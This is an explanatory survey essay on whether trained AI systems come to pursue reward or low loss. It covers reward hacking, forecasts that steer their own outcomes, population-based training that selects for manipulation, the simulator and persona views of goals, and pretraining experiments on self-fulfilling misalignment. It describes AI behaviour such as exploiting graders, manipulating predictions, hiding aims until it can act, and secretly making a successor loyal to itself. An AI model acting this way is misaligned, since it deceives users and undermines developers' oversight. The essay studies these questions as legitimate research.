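This response works well for robots but less well for language models. A coding model in a sealed test environment can attempt thousands of bad solutions and waste only computing time, so it may well find ways to exploit the grader, though it can still try only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The theorems also apply only to situations covered by an agent's training. A network could get the highest possible reward in those situations with a memorised list of good actions, and the theorems couldn't be used to predict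 what it would do anywhere else.

Planning agents are a more direct exception. A planner predicts the results of several courses of action and chooses the one with the highest predicted score. If that score is the reward, the planner pursues reward by design. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay was about "model-free" policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's tendencies without giving it a planner.

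It can be hard to say what a program that plans ahead is pursuing. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Turner says it mostly pursues the network's learned estimates, not the reward. Critics say the estimates only save computing time, because a long enough search would reach the end of every line of play and correct any mistakes. When programs of this kind are ahead, they will give up territory to make winning more certain, which suggests they pursue winning rather than a cruder stand-in for it.

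Both descriptions can be right, depending on how far the search goes. A short search relies heavily on learned estimates, which can track the wrong thing, as CoinRun's critic did. A program that pursues winning also doesn't necessarily pursue the number that records a win. No legal move lets AlphaZero tamper with that number, so we can't tell from its play which of the two it pursues.

Language models can be part of a similar system. Software can have a model write 20 answers, score them all with a reward model, and show the user only the one with the highest score. The system as a whole searches for high reward, but the language model writes the same answers as it would without the scoring.

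### Agents that see their scores

A network trained without a planner may still learn to behave like one, which blurs the division between planners and other agents. Critics of Turner's essay illustrate this with a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives reward. A simple network trained on this choice with REINFORCE, and given no information about past results, learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one.

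We can also train a network with a memory, showing it the reward after each pull and switching the levers from time to time. After training, with its weights fixed, this network reacts differently to a switch. It pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and changes to the other one. The same training algorithm has produced an agent that keeps tending towards reward when circumstances change. This is called meta-learning, because the network has learned a way of learning.

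The example shows that REINFORCE can produce agents that pursue reward. But it depends on an exception to Ringer's first step, since here the reward is an input. Coding agents are often in a similar position. They don't see the number that the learner uses, but they can run tests, read the results and revise their code within one attempt.

However, an agent that responds to its scores doesn't necessarily value them over the task. The levers do nothing except give reward, so an experimenter can't offer the network a choice between the task and the reward. A coding agent that reads "3 tests failed" and fixes its program could be aiming for working software, passing tests or a high score.

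Some critics go further and say that Turner's thesis covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of algorithms, which excludes people and language models. This misdescribes the algorithms, because developers still commonly train language models with descendants of REINFORCE. But the critics are right that the name of the algorithm doesn't determine what the network has learned. Turner's essay makes two claims. The objections don't refute the first, that reward isn't by definition an agent's aim. The second, that agents trained by deep RL won't primarily value reward, is a prediction about particular systems and could be wrong.

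### Models that already know about reward

The prediction relied partly on the idea that an agent would already have other aims by the time it could think about reward. The cleaning robot learns about rubbish long before it understands its button, and people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

Turner no longer endorses applying this argument to language models. They learn about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning from pretraining text, so thoughts about reward can occur from the first step of RL, and training can reinforce them if they lead to high scores. In the original essay, Turner noted not having yet analysed how pretraining changes an agent's initial computations. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary RL, and denies that reward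 hacking by itself is evidence of it.

Whether training would reinforce such thoughts depends on how useful they are compared with the alternatives. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay, studies this with a mathematical model in which each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on habits specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and either can eventually reach a perfect score.

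On a single task, habits can improve quickly enough that the difference in scores disappears, and so does the pressure towards reasoning about reward. With many tasks, that reasoning has an advantage if it carries over from one to another. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and practice on each also strengthens the tendency to reason about reward on every other task by a tenth as much. The tendency then grows about 11 times as fast as it would on one task (1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9). In the model, greater variety therefore favours reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking starts with an average advantage in skill over the habits and carries over at least as well as they do.

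This result is uncomfortable because more variety also fixed CoinRun. Varied levels taught that agent to distinguish the coin from its location, but a language model trained on varied tasks might learn that a grader is the only thing they all share. However, *Physics of RL* calls its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task by habit does nothing to improve performance when the model reasons about reward. It also finds that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, even with unlimited training.

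Two models could also go through the same RL with the same grader and end up reasoning differently because of what they tended to do at the start. In the gradient formula above, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01 when a model aims at reward in 1% of its attempts and 0.25 when it does so in half of them, so the same advantage in score has about 25 times as much effect in the second case. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from July 2026, describes this as the rich getting richer.

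The case for expecting some reward-seeking is that tracking the grader is a reliable strategy under almost any reward function, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) puts it. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that training favours a family of related motivations just as much as reward-seeking, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. So Turner's point about correlates applies even to agents that think about their training.

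### What would wanting low loss look like?

Turner extends the argument to losses, which also change a network without being given to it. "Wanting low loss" could mean at least two things. A model might want the number stored in the training computer to be low, and would rather overwrite that number than predict well. Or it might want its predictions to match the text, and would try to predict well even if nobody computed a loss. Ordinary predictions don't show whether a network has either of these wants or simply turns text into probabilities, because in training all three kinds of network would give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is".

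They could behave differently when a model writes text. Suppose a model has learned to predict records of fair coin tosses, giving heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Its average loss is about 0.69 per toss, and no predictor can do better on such records. When software samples from the model, it writes tosses that look just as random. A model that wanted low loss on whatever text was in front of it could do much better by writing "heads" every time and predicting it with certainty. (Whether training on prediction could teach a model to steer text in this way is a separate question.)

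A network may well contain information about its loss. If the model's original probabilities in the three-token example were accurate, its average loss would be about 0.83, which anyone could calculate from those probabilities. A weather forecast that gives a 50% chance of rain also implies how wrong it is likely to be. In both cases the information only reflects uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the model wants low loss.

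The evidence in this debate comes mostly from RL, and none of it shows a network trained only on prediction giving up accurate predictions for a lower loss. A base model could write a story about a computer that wants a low loss, but that would show that it can predict such a character, as one would expect from its training text.

Turner's concession about reward applies less clearly to loss, even though pretrained models know what a loss is. In RL, thinking about the grader can help a model find a higher-scoring answer, for example by working out which cases a test suite probably leaves out. In pretraining, a model lowers its loss by predicting the next token better, and knowing that a program will take the logarithm of a probability is almost no help in predicting that token.

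## Does predicting text teach a model to influence what it predicts?

Ordinary pretraining gives a model no incentive to influence what it predicts, because the text already exists and the model's predictions can't change it. But pretraining can teach a model to prepare for later tokens, which may lead it to plan ahead when it writes. Training on a prediction loss can favour models that influence what they predict if a model's predictions change its later data and developers or software then select between models by their results.

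### The worry

Steven Byrnes had hoped that a system trained purely on prediction might be safe, as he recalls in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). In *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (2019), a post he labelled as brainstorming, he describes how this could go wrong. Suppose researchers ask a system to complete "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is" and then train it on articles about whatever material it names. Suppose also that papers on hematite are clear, while those on pyrite are confusing. If the system chooses its answer by how coherent the whole story is, it might answer "hematite" because the articles that follow will be easier to read. In another, stranger example, the system outputs a plea for help from inside a computer chip because it predicts that an alarmed operator will respond by feeding it zeros, which are very easy to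 predict.

A commenter on the post objected that the solar cell problem depends on how software picks an answer. If a system gives pyrite a probability of 60% and hematite 40%, and 100 equally likely articles could follow "pyrite" but only 10 could follow "hematite", then each hematite article has a probability of 4% and each pyrite article 0.6%. A program that searches for the most likely complete text would therefore answer "hematite", while one that samples one token at a time would answer "pyrite" 60% of the time, regardless of how many articles could follow. Byrnes agreed that a consistent predictor wouldn't make this mistake, but thought that a system relying on rough rules of thumb might.

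Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible. Nuño Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020) lists the dangers in the story. People act on the forecasts and so make them come true. A grim world would also suit the system's objective if it were predictable enough. One passage describes Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever as "a nice reliable outcome". Part of the network also starts to think strategically and makes some predictions worse for its own purposes. The learning algorithm keeps this part because the information it provides outweighs the errors it causes.

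### Where the gradients go

Whether training favours any of this depends on which outputs get credit for a lower loss. Let $h_i$ be a model's activations at position $i$ in one of its middle layers, and let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial h_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h_i}$$

The first term on the right is the effect on the prediction of the next token. The sum is the effect on later predictions through attention, which also helped build the Othello network's representation of the board.

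There is no such sum for the probabilities that the model outputs. They affect only the loss at their own position, because in pretraining the program takes the next input from the document instead of sampling it from the model's predictions. If a document reads "Today, the EU passed a law on potatoes", the model gets "potatoes" as its next input even if it gave most of its probability to a plea for help. Giving probability to the plea raises the loss at that position without making any later token easier to predict, so gradient descent lowers that probability.

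Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) argues that gradient descent would do little to encourage manipulation even if a model's answers could change its later data. Suppose an honest answer to one question has a loss of 1.0, and the next question then has a loss of 3.0. A manipulative answer has a loss of 1.2 but makes the next question easier, with a loss of 1.0. Manipulation gives the lower total, 2.2 against 4.0, but on the first question the gradient favours the honest answer. On the second, the update strengthens whatever helped answer the question as given, without accounting for how a different first answer would have changed that question.

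In symbols, if the data $D$ depends on the weights, the full effect of a weight change on the loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L(\theta, D(\theta)) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\,\frac{dD}{d\theta}$$

and supervised training computes only the first term. The second is the benefit of changing the data. Reinforcement learning can estimate it, because it credits earlier actions with later results.

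Demski calls these "very rough intuitions", and the essay points out a gap in them. If the same weights produce the manipulative answer and exploit the easy question that follows, training on the easy question could accidentally strengthen the manipulation. Usually this wouldn't last, because other parts of the network could learn to answer the easy question without incurring the 0.2 penalty, and would gradually take over. That would be harder if the network already contained a single planning process that did both.

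### Preparing for later tokens

The effect of later losses on earlier activations could produce something like planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much it does in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They distinguish two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about tokens several places ahead. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is of no use for the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the computations that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. To distinguish between these, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the gradient from later losses to earlier activations.

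The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position the model reads a random number and usually has to output it, but occasionally it must output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer model can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. When the sum was required 1% of the time, a normal model reached a loss of 0.096 on the paper's scale. A myopic model reached 1.10, hardly better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The normal model had learned to prepare even though about 90% of the sines it computed would never be used.

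The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A model with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. The myopic model did slightly better early in a passage, where it could put all its computation into the next token, and then fell behind. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of context came without deliberate preparation. In another family of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size. The gap also depends on the text and the model, since Rofin and colleagues found a much larger one on children's stories.

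Rofin and colleagues also looked for pre-caching in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time from its activations and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. The features that mattered mostly for later predictions tended to contribute less to guessing tokens up to five places ahead. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but they read off the future tokens with a simple linear formula, which might miss more complicated plans.

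Rhyme is a better test of planning, because a poet often has to choose the last word of a line before the words leading up to it. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes this way. *What's the plan?* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. As evidence, it required both a representation of the coming rhyme at the end of the first line and words in the second line that help to reach it. It reported evidence of implicit planning across this range of sizes, including in question answering, where a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first.

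Other experiments suggest that planning is rarer or less complete. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three model families they tested, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. The other models kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the rhyme represented in Qwen-3 models, and the versions with 8 to 14 billion weights changed both the final word and the words before it. But when the models continued from the changed earlier words without the alteration, they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

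If a model plans a rhyme, it influences its own later text. In training, preparing for "night" helped it predict a line that a poet had already written. When the model writes a line itself, the same preparation can lead it to choose words that let the line end in "night".

This is different from making text easier to predict, which in the coin-toss example would mean writing "heads" every time. In the post, Byrnes asked for someone to test whether language models make manipulative predictions. The rhyme experiments don't answer this because they test whether models plan, not whether they prefer predictable endings.

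### When predictions change the outcome

Outside pretraining, predictions often affect what happens, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting impossible, since people would act on any forecast with enough authority. Some forecasts lead people to prevent what was predicted. Sempere's examples include a 2014 projection that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015, which helped trigger the international response that kept the number far lower.

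Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody expects it to, but a published forecast frightens depositors and adds 0.6 times the forecast probability:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.46 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.56 |

Only the 25% forecast is accurate. If a developer keeps retraining the model on what happened to similar banks, its forecasts will approach 25%, because a forecast of 10% leads to failures in 16% of cases, and a forecast of 16% leads to about 20%. Each round of training fits the model to the outcomes without accounting for the model's effect on them. A training method that included this effect would settle near 5%, where the loss is lowest, and understate the risk by more than half. The loss is lower there because the forecast makes the bank safer and so more predictable. This is good for depositors,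 but in other cases the most predictable outcome could be bad.

Retraining can cause harm even when it doesn't push a model to influence events. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts are always possible however they influence events, but also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable. An older paper that Sempere quotes makes a similar point about elections, where several forecasts can exist that would each come true if published, and some of them would change who wins.

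Developers could also deliberately train models in ways that favor influencing the data they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the aim of performative prediction research as finding methods whose models do well on the data they themselves bring about. Such a method may succeed partly by influencing the data.

### Selecting between models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is the main demonstration that a supervised loss can teach a model to influence what it predicts. It studies cases where a model's behaviour changes the data it later receives, and when training leads the model to exploit this.

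In the simplest test, a learner receives no inputs, predicts two random numbers at each step, and is scored on squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero then has an average error of 2 per step. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for one number has an average error of about 1.25, because its error rises by about 0.25 on that number and falls by 1 on the other.

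Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced this behavior. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often ended up steering. The loss formula hadn't changed, but the outer loop compared learners after their predictions had taken effect. Any learner that had drifted above 0.5 faced an easier task, got a lower loss and was more likely to be copied.

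In a second test, a reinforcement learning agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent only on the immediate reward, so it should have learned never to cooperate. With REINFORCE alone, it did. Adding population-based training often made it cooperate, especially with large populations and frequent selection.

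This result can also occur without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it also counted only immediate rewards. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards and the method overestimates its value. The agent learned to cooperate only when the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured cooperation.

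They also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learned by supervised training to predict which article a user would click, and its predictions determined the top story. Seeing a story increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top story became more likely to return, so some shift in the audience was built in. Adding population-based training, with 20 networks selected for accuracy every ten steps, raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users faster and their interests more overall. At the same level of accuracy, networks trained with population-based training caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below.

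Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to steer by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any steering benefited a competitor. In the two simple tests, this reduced steering to nearly its original level, although with small populations and very frequent selection the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The swapping didn't help on the simulated news site.

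The experiments show that selection can produce steering without a system needing to represent its influence or want a low loss. But the systems tested are tiny compared with a language model, and the experiments don't show how often selection would produce steering in larger ones.

### Models trained in 2026

Language models in 2026 still learn to predict text that exists before the training step begins, so the argument about gradients applies to pretraining and to supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers.

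Some model outputs become training data for later models, as GPT-3's did for GPT-3.5. This doesn't by itself favour steering, because the next model's loss can't change the weights of the model that wrote the text. Training would favour steering only if steering made text more likely to get into the next training set. People who choose which outputs to keep select for whatever they like, which need not be predictable text.

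Developers also run outer loops when they compare training runs and keep the best. These are less likely to select for influence than Krueger and colleagues' loops, because they usually involve far fewer candidates and because a model can't change the questions on a fixed test. But a company that chose between versions of a chatbot by how many users returned a month later would be selecting for influence on users, even if it had trained every version on prediction alone.

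Deployed models can change the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes these performative effects as expected whenever a model's predictions concern people. These effects change a language model's weights only if the changed outcomes affect further training or selection.

Reinforcement learning, a standard part of training assistants, is the most direct exception. The score for a finished answer also applies to the early tokens that led to it, so an assistant can learn at this stage to steer a conversation or task, even though pretraining did not encourage steering.

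## Can a model trained only to predict have goals?

Whether a model trained only to predict can have goals depends partly on the definition of "goal". If the definition is based on behaviour, such a model can have goals, with qualifications, because the right prompt can make it work steadily towards an outcome. It probably can't if the definition is based on how the model learned. Researchers also disagree about questions that no definition can settle, such as whether larger predictors will develop aims of their own.

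### Behaviour and representation

Under the behavioural definition, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps tending towards when circumstances change. This definition is awkward to apply to a language model because the prompt is one of the circumstances. A model prompted to write as a smuggler will plan a route, and if the border closes it will plan another. If the prompt describes a customs officer instead, the same weights produce plans to catch the smuggler, so the goal is stable only while the prompt stays the same. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) mentions this kind of inconsistency as a reason for doubting that language models are agents.

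The same paper defines a desire as a representation of a target state to be achieved. To test for one, an experimenter would have to find a representation of some outcome in the model's activations, change it, and check whether the model starts working towards the new outcome. Finding the representation alone isn't enough, because a model that predicts people well will represent what those people want.

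*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires under many theories of what those are. Language agents are systems built on language models that keep their beliefs and plans as English sentences. But such an agent's goal is in the text the model reads, so this conclusion gives little evidence about the network alone.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both kinds of test. In one example, researchers trained classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback, and treated sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier could succeed by detecting how a network was trained, even if none of the networks had a goal.

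### Learning from consequences

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) looks at a system's history. He starts from the idea that natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood, because hearts that did so helped their owners survive. The heart still has no goal. Training similarly gives an image classifier the function of labelling pictures, without making it an agent.

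For Butlin, a goal requires a learning process that favours outputs because of what they make possible later. Q-learning, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, does this by changing its estimate of an action's value according to the error

$$\delta = R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose a knight move has no immediate reward but allows a capture with a reward of 1. All estimates start at zero, and each update adds the whole error to the estimate. The first time the program makes the capture, its estimate for the capture rises to 1. The next time it makes the knight move, with a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so its estimate for the knight move rises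 to 0.9 because of the capture that move allows.

Pretraining has no equivalent step, so Butlin denies that base models are agents. Butlin also denies that a network is an agent if it was trained by supervised learning to copy every move of a reinforcement learning agent. The consequences of the moves explain why the original agent makes them, but those consequences affect the copy only through its training data. A reinforcement learning agent remains an agent after its weights are frozen, because its history still explains its actions.

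Butlin argues that a language model can't choose a word to make later words possible unless its outputs affected its inputs during training. The experiments on rhyme challenge this claim, because some models seem to have learned from finished poems to choose words that lead to a planned rhyme. Butlin could reply that the poets chose those words for their consequences and the model copied the pattern. This reply would preserve the definition but make it less useful for predicting what a model will do.

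It is also unclear what goal a history of reward would give an agent. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about natural agents, De Font-Reaulx (2026) says that in standard reinforcement learning one number both updates the agent and defines what it is trying to achieve, but that it is hard to find anything in people that does both.

Innate signals from food or injury are simple enough to drive learning. But if people also aimed at those signals, they would value science and love only as ways of getting more of them, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. People more plausibly aim at acquired goals, such as their children doing well. It is hard to explain how they acquire these goals, though, since learning a new goal seems to require already having something to aim at.

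De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals are evidence about another quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. The argument compares this to sight. We judge an object's distance from the light on our retinas, but we see the object, not the retina. An agent like this could discount a reward signal it knew to be artificial, as we discount a familiar optical illusion.

This proposal, which is about animals and people, separates an agent's goal from its reward, whereas Butlin ties the goal to greater reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin was failing at its own goal on Butlin's account, but succeeding at a different goal under the behavioural definition.

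### The simulator view

On the simulator view, goals belong to the characters a model predicts, not to the model. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern how people and rocks move but don't have the people's goals. A predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of competence up to its own.

Part of the argument is that a lower loss means a more accurate predictor, but not necessarily a more determined agent. The human text used for training records people with incompatible goals, who often pursue them badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, don't correspond to anyone's action. When the next token is uncertain, a model lowers its expected loss by spreading probability over several options, but uncertainty gives an agent maximising some outcome no general reason to act more randomly.

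Some people who use base models describe them as agents that care only about playing roles. Janus objects that we should expect such an agent to try to make its text easier to predict, improve its own predictions and avoid being switched off. Janus wouldn't expect a base model to do any of this, and had seen no evidence of a separate agent behind the roles.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the view with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks what the object was. If the person regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. It had never settled on one. Similarly, a prompt may be compatible with many characters who want different things, and the text narrows them down as it goes. (A chatbot could settle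 on an object by writing it in hidden notes, as Shanahan and colleagues point out. It could presumably record a goal the same way.)

"Role play with large language models" denies that the underlying simulator has beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". But it concedes that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the character can act through email or other tools, since a simulated blackmailer with an email account can do real harm. The view is useful mainly for predicting when such a character will appear and whether changing the prompt will get rid of it.

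### The persona view

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. They think it makes sense to talk about this character's goals even if it is a mistake to attribute goals to the network. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred result.

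They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even though none of the characters had that goal.

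One of their experiments tests for preferences outside the Assistant's replies. The prompt is an unfinished message from a user who will flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means planning to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it favoured the outcome with the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

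The result is good evidence that the post-trained model was no longer a pure predictor, but it doesn't show where the bias comes from. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the character's traits may affect other text the network generates. The base model's result fits the simulator view, but the test could detect only preferences that resembled Claude's. A base model with preferences unrelated to these tasks would also have scored near 50%.

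### Planners inside a predictor

Other researchers expect training on prediction to produce internal planners once models are large enough. A network has limited computation, so it has to select what to work out at each position and what to keep for later tokens. Training could produce fixed rules for this selection, but a network that compared the likely results of several options might predict varied text better, and gradient descent would then favour it.

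Such a planner would manage the network's own calculations, so it could arise without any incentive to influence the text. The experiments on pre-caching show that networks compute things for later use, but they could do this by following a fixed pattern learned in training, without comparing options.

In a further step, the planner could acquire an aim beyond prediction and keep predicting well only because doing so serves that aim. Such a model would look like an ordinary predictor on every test until it had an opportunity to act differently, which makes the possibility both worrying and hard to test. It remains speculative, and none of the experiments described so far found such a planner in a model trained only on prediction.

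### One chess game, two players

Suppose a base model is continuing the written record of a chess game, and the record begins with the players' ratings. If White is rated 2600, the model plays White's moves like a professional. If White is rated 900, the same model, with identical weights, plays the same position like a beginner and loses its queen. Does the model have the goal of winning?

Real systems come close to this. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model that reads both players' ratings before the moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small models only to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. The larger one won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

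The model had also learned to estimate how good the players were. Karvonen found a direction in the activations that separated strong players from weak ones, and subtracting it cut the model's win rate to 11.9%. When games started from 20 random moves, the model won 16.7% of them, and adding the same direction raised this to 43.2%. The random moves may have looked like weak play, leading the model to predict more bad moves.

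By the behavioural definition, the model with the 2600 prompt has the goal of winning, provided it keeps finding ways to win against different defences. The 900 prompt is less clear, because beginners want to win too. We can test this by giving the model positions with wins that a beginner would see. If it takes them, it still tends towards winning, but with less skill. A player losing on purpose would be a better contrast, because they would avoid even the obvious wins.

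This makes weak play hard to interpret. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a similar problem with a chess model that follows written descriptions of a style. If a model loses more games when told to attack at all costs and sacrifice material, it may be following the instruction or playing badly, and the drop in strength alone isn't enough to tell which.

Across all prompts, the network doesn't tend towards winning. If it did, it should play better than a 900 rating implies whenever it could. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network trained to predict human moves at a given rating, in positions where it blundered at the lowest ratings and found the best move at higher ones. Probes of its activations for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, were about 96% accurate on average, with little difference between ratings.

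Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, with a separate version for each type of position. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training that layer only on activations from the highest rating still gave 80.0%. So even when the network was predicting beginners' moves, it had most of the information it needed to play well, but its original last layer didn't use that information to choose the best move. One would expect this of a network that matches the player it is predicting, not of one that has winning as a goal. They don't claim that general language models work the same way.

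We can't yet tell whether these models have goals under the definition based on representations. The direction in Karvonen's model affects which moves it chooses, but it represents skill rather than a desired result. Allie also estimates how good a position is, but it can predict who will win without aiming for that result. To show that a model has a goal in this sense, we would need to find a representation of a desired result, change it from "White wins" to "Black wins", and see the model start choosing moves that lose when it plays White.

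On Butlin's account, the model doesn't have the goal of winning at either rating, because its moves never affected the next position in training. A program that learned the same moves through reinforcement learning, with reward for winning, would have that goal. On the simulator view, the simulated players at both ratings want to win, but the network doesn't. The persona view adds little here, because a base model has no default character. If a user asked a post-trained model to play like a beginner, its Assistant character might be trying to help the user while playing someone who was trying to win.

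### Disagreements about words and about predictions

Some of these disagreements are about words. Two chess programs could make the same move in every position and Butlin would still call only one of them an agent, so their games could not settle the disagreement. Butlin accepts that people use "goal" in several ways and offers the account as one of them. Attributing the will to win to the simulated player rather than to "the model with this prompt" is also largely a choice of description, since we would expect the same moves either way.

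The disagreement about the role-player, by contrast, has consequences we could observe. If a base model wanted to predict well, it should sometimes sacrifice accuracy now to make later text easier to predict, and it should do this under many unrelated prompts. If the simulator view is right, any such behaviour should depend on the character and disappear when the prompt changes. For assistants, the question is whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's character would still be surprised by what the system did. Marks and colleagues don't know, and they expect that a lot more post-training could give a network aims that don't come from any character. The hypothesis about internal planners can also be tested, but probably only by examining the network's internal computations, because a model that hid its aims well could pass every behavioural test.

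## How does training text change what a model pursues?

Training text can change how a model behaves in situations the text never shows, even if the model only learns to predict the next token. Documents about how AI systems behave can have this effect, as can examples of one narrow bad habit, or even lists of numbers generated by another model with an unusual trait. Many of these effects weaken with later training or appear only in some models, and few of the experiments test whether a model keeps working towards an outcome when circumstances change.

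### Pretraining on text about AI

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model trained on them might learn to predict such behaviour from AI systems, and then produce it when a prompt identifies it as an AI system. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each version trained on about 550 billion tokens, and the versions differed mainly in their text about AI. The baseline used ordinary web text. For another version, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile machines, about 9% of the total. For others, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of all tokens,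 in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and either misbehaved or behaved well. They call this kind of data selection alignment pretraining.

They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. No documents covered the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters on AI safety. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer:

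| Text about AI | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

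Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even on the held-out questions. The misaligned examples had little effect when Tice and colleagues spread them throughout training, but a large effect when they added them in a short extra stage at the end, which used less than a tenth as much invented text.

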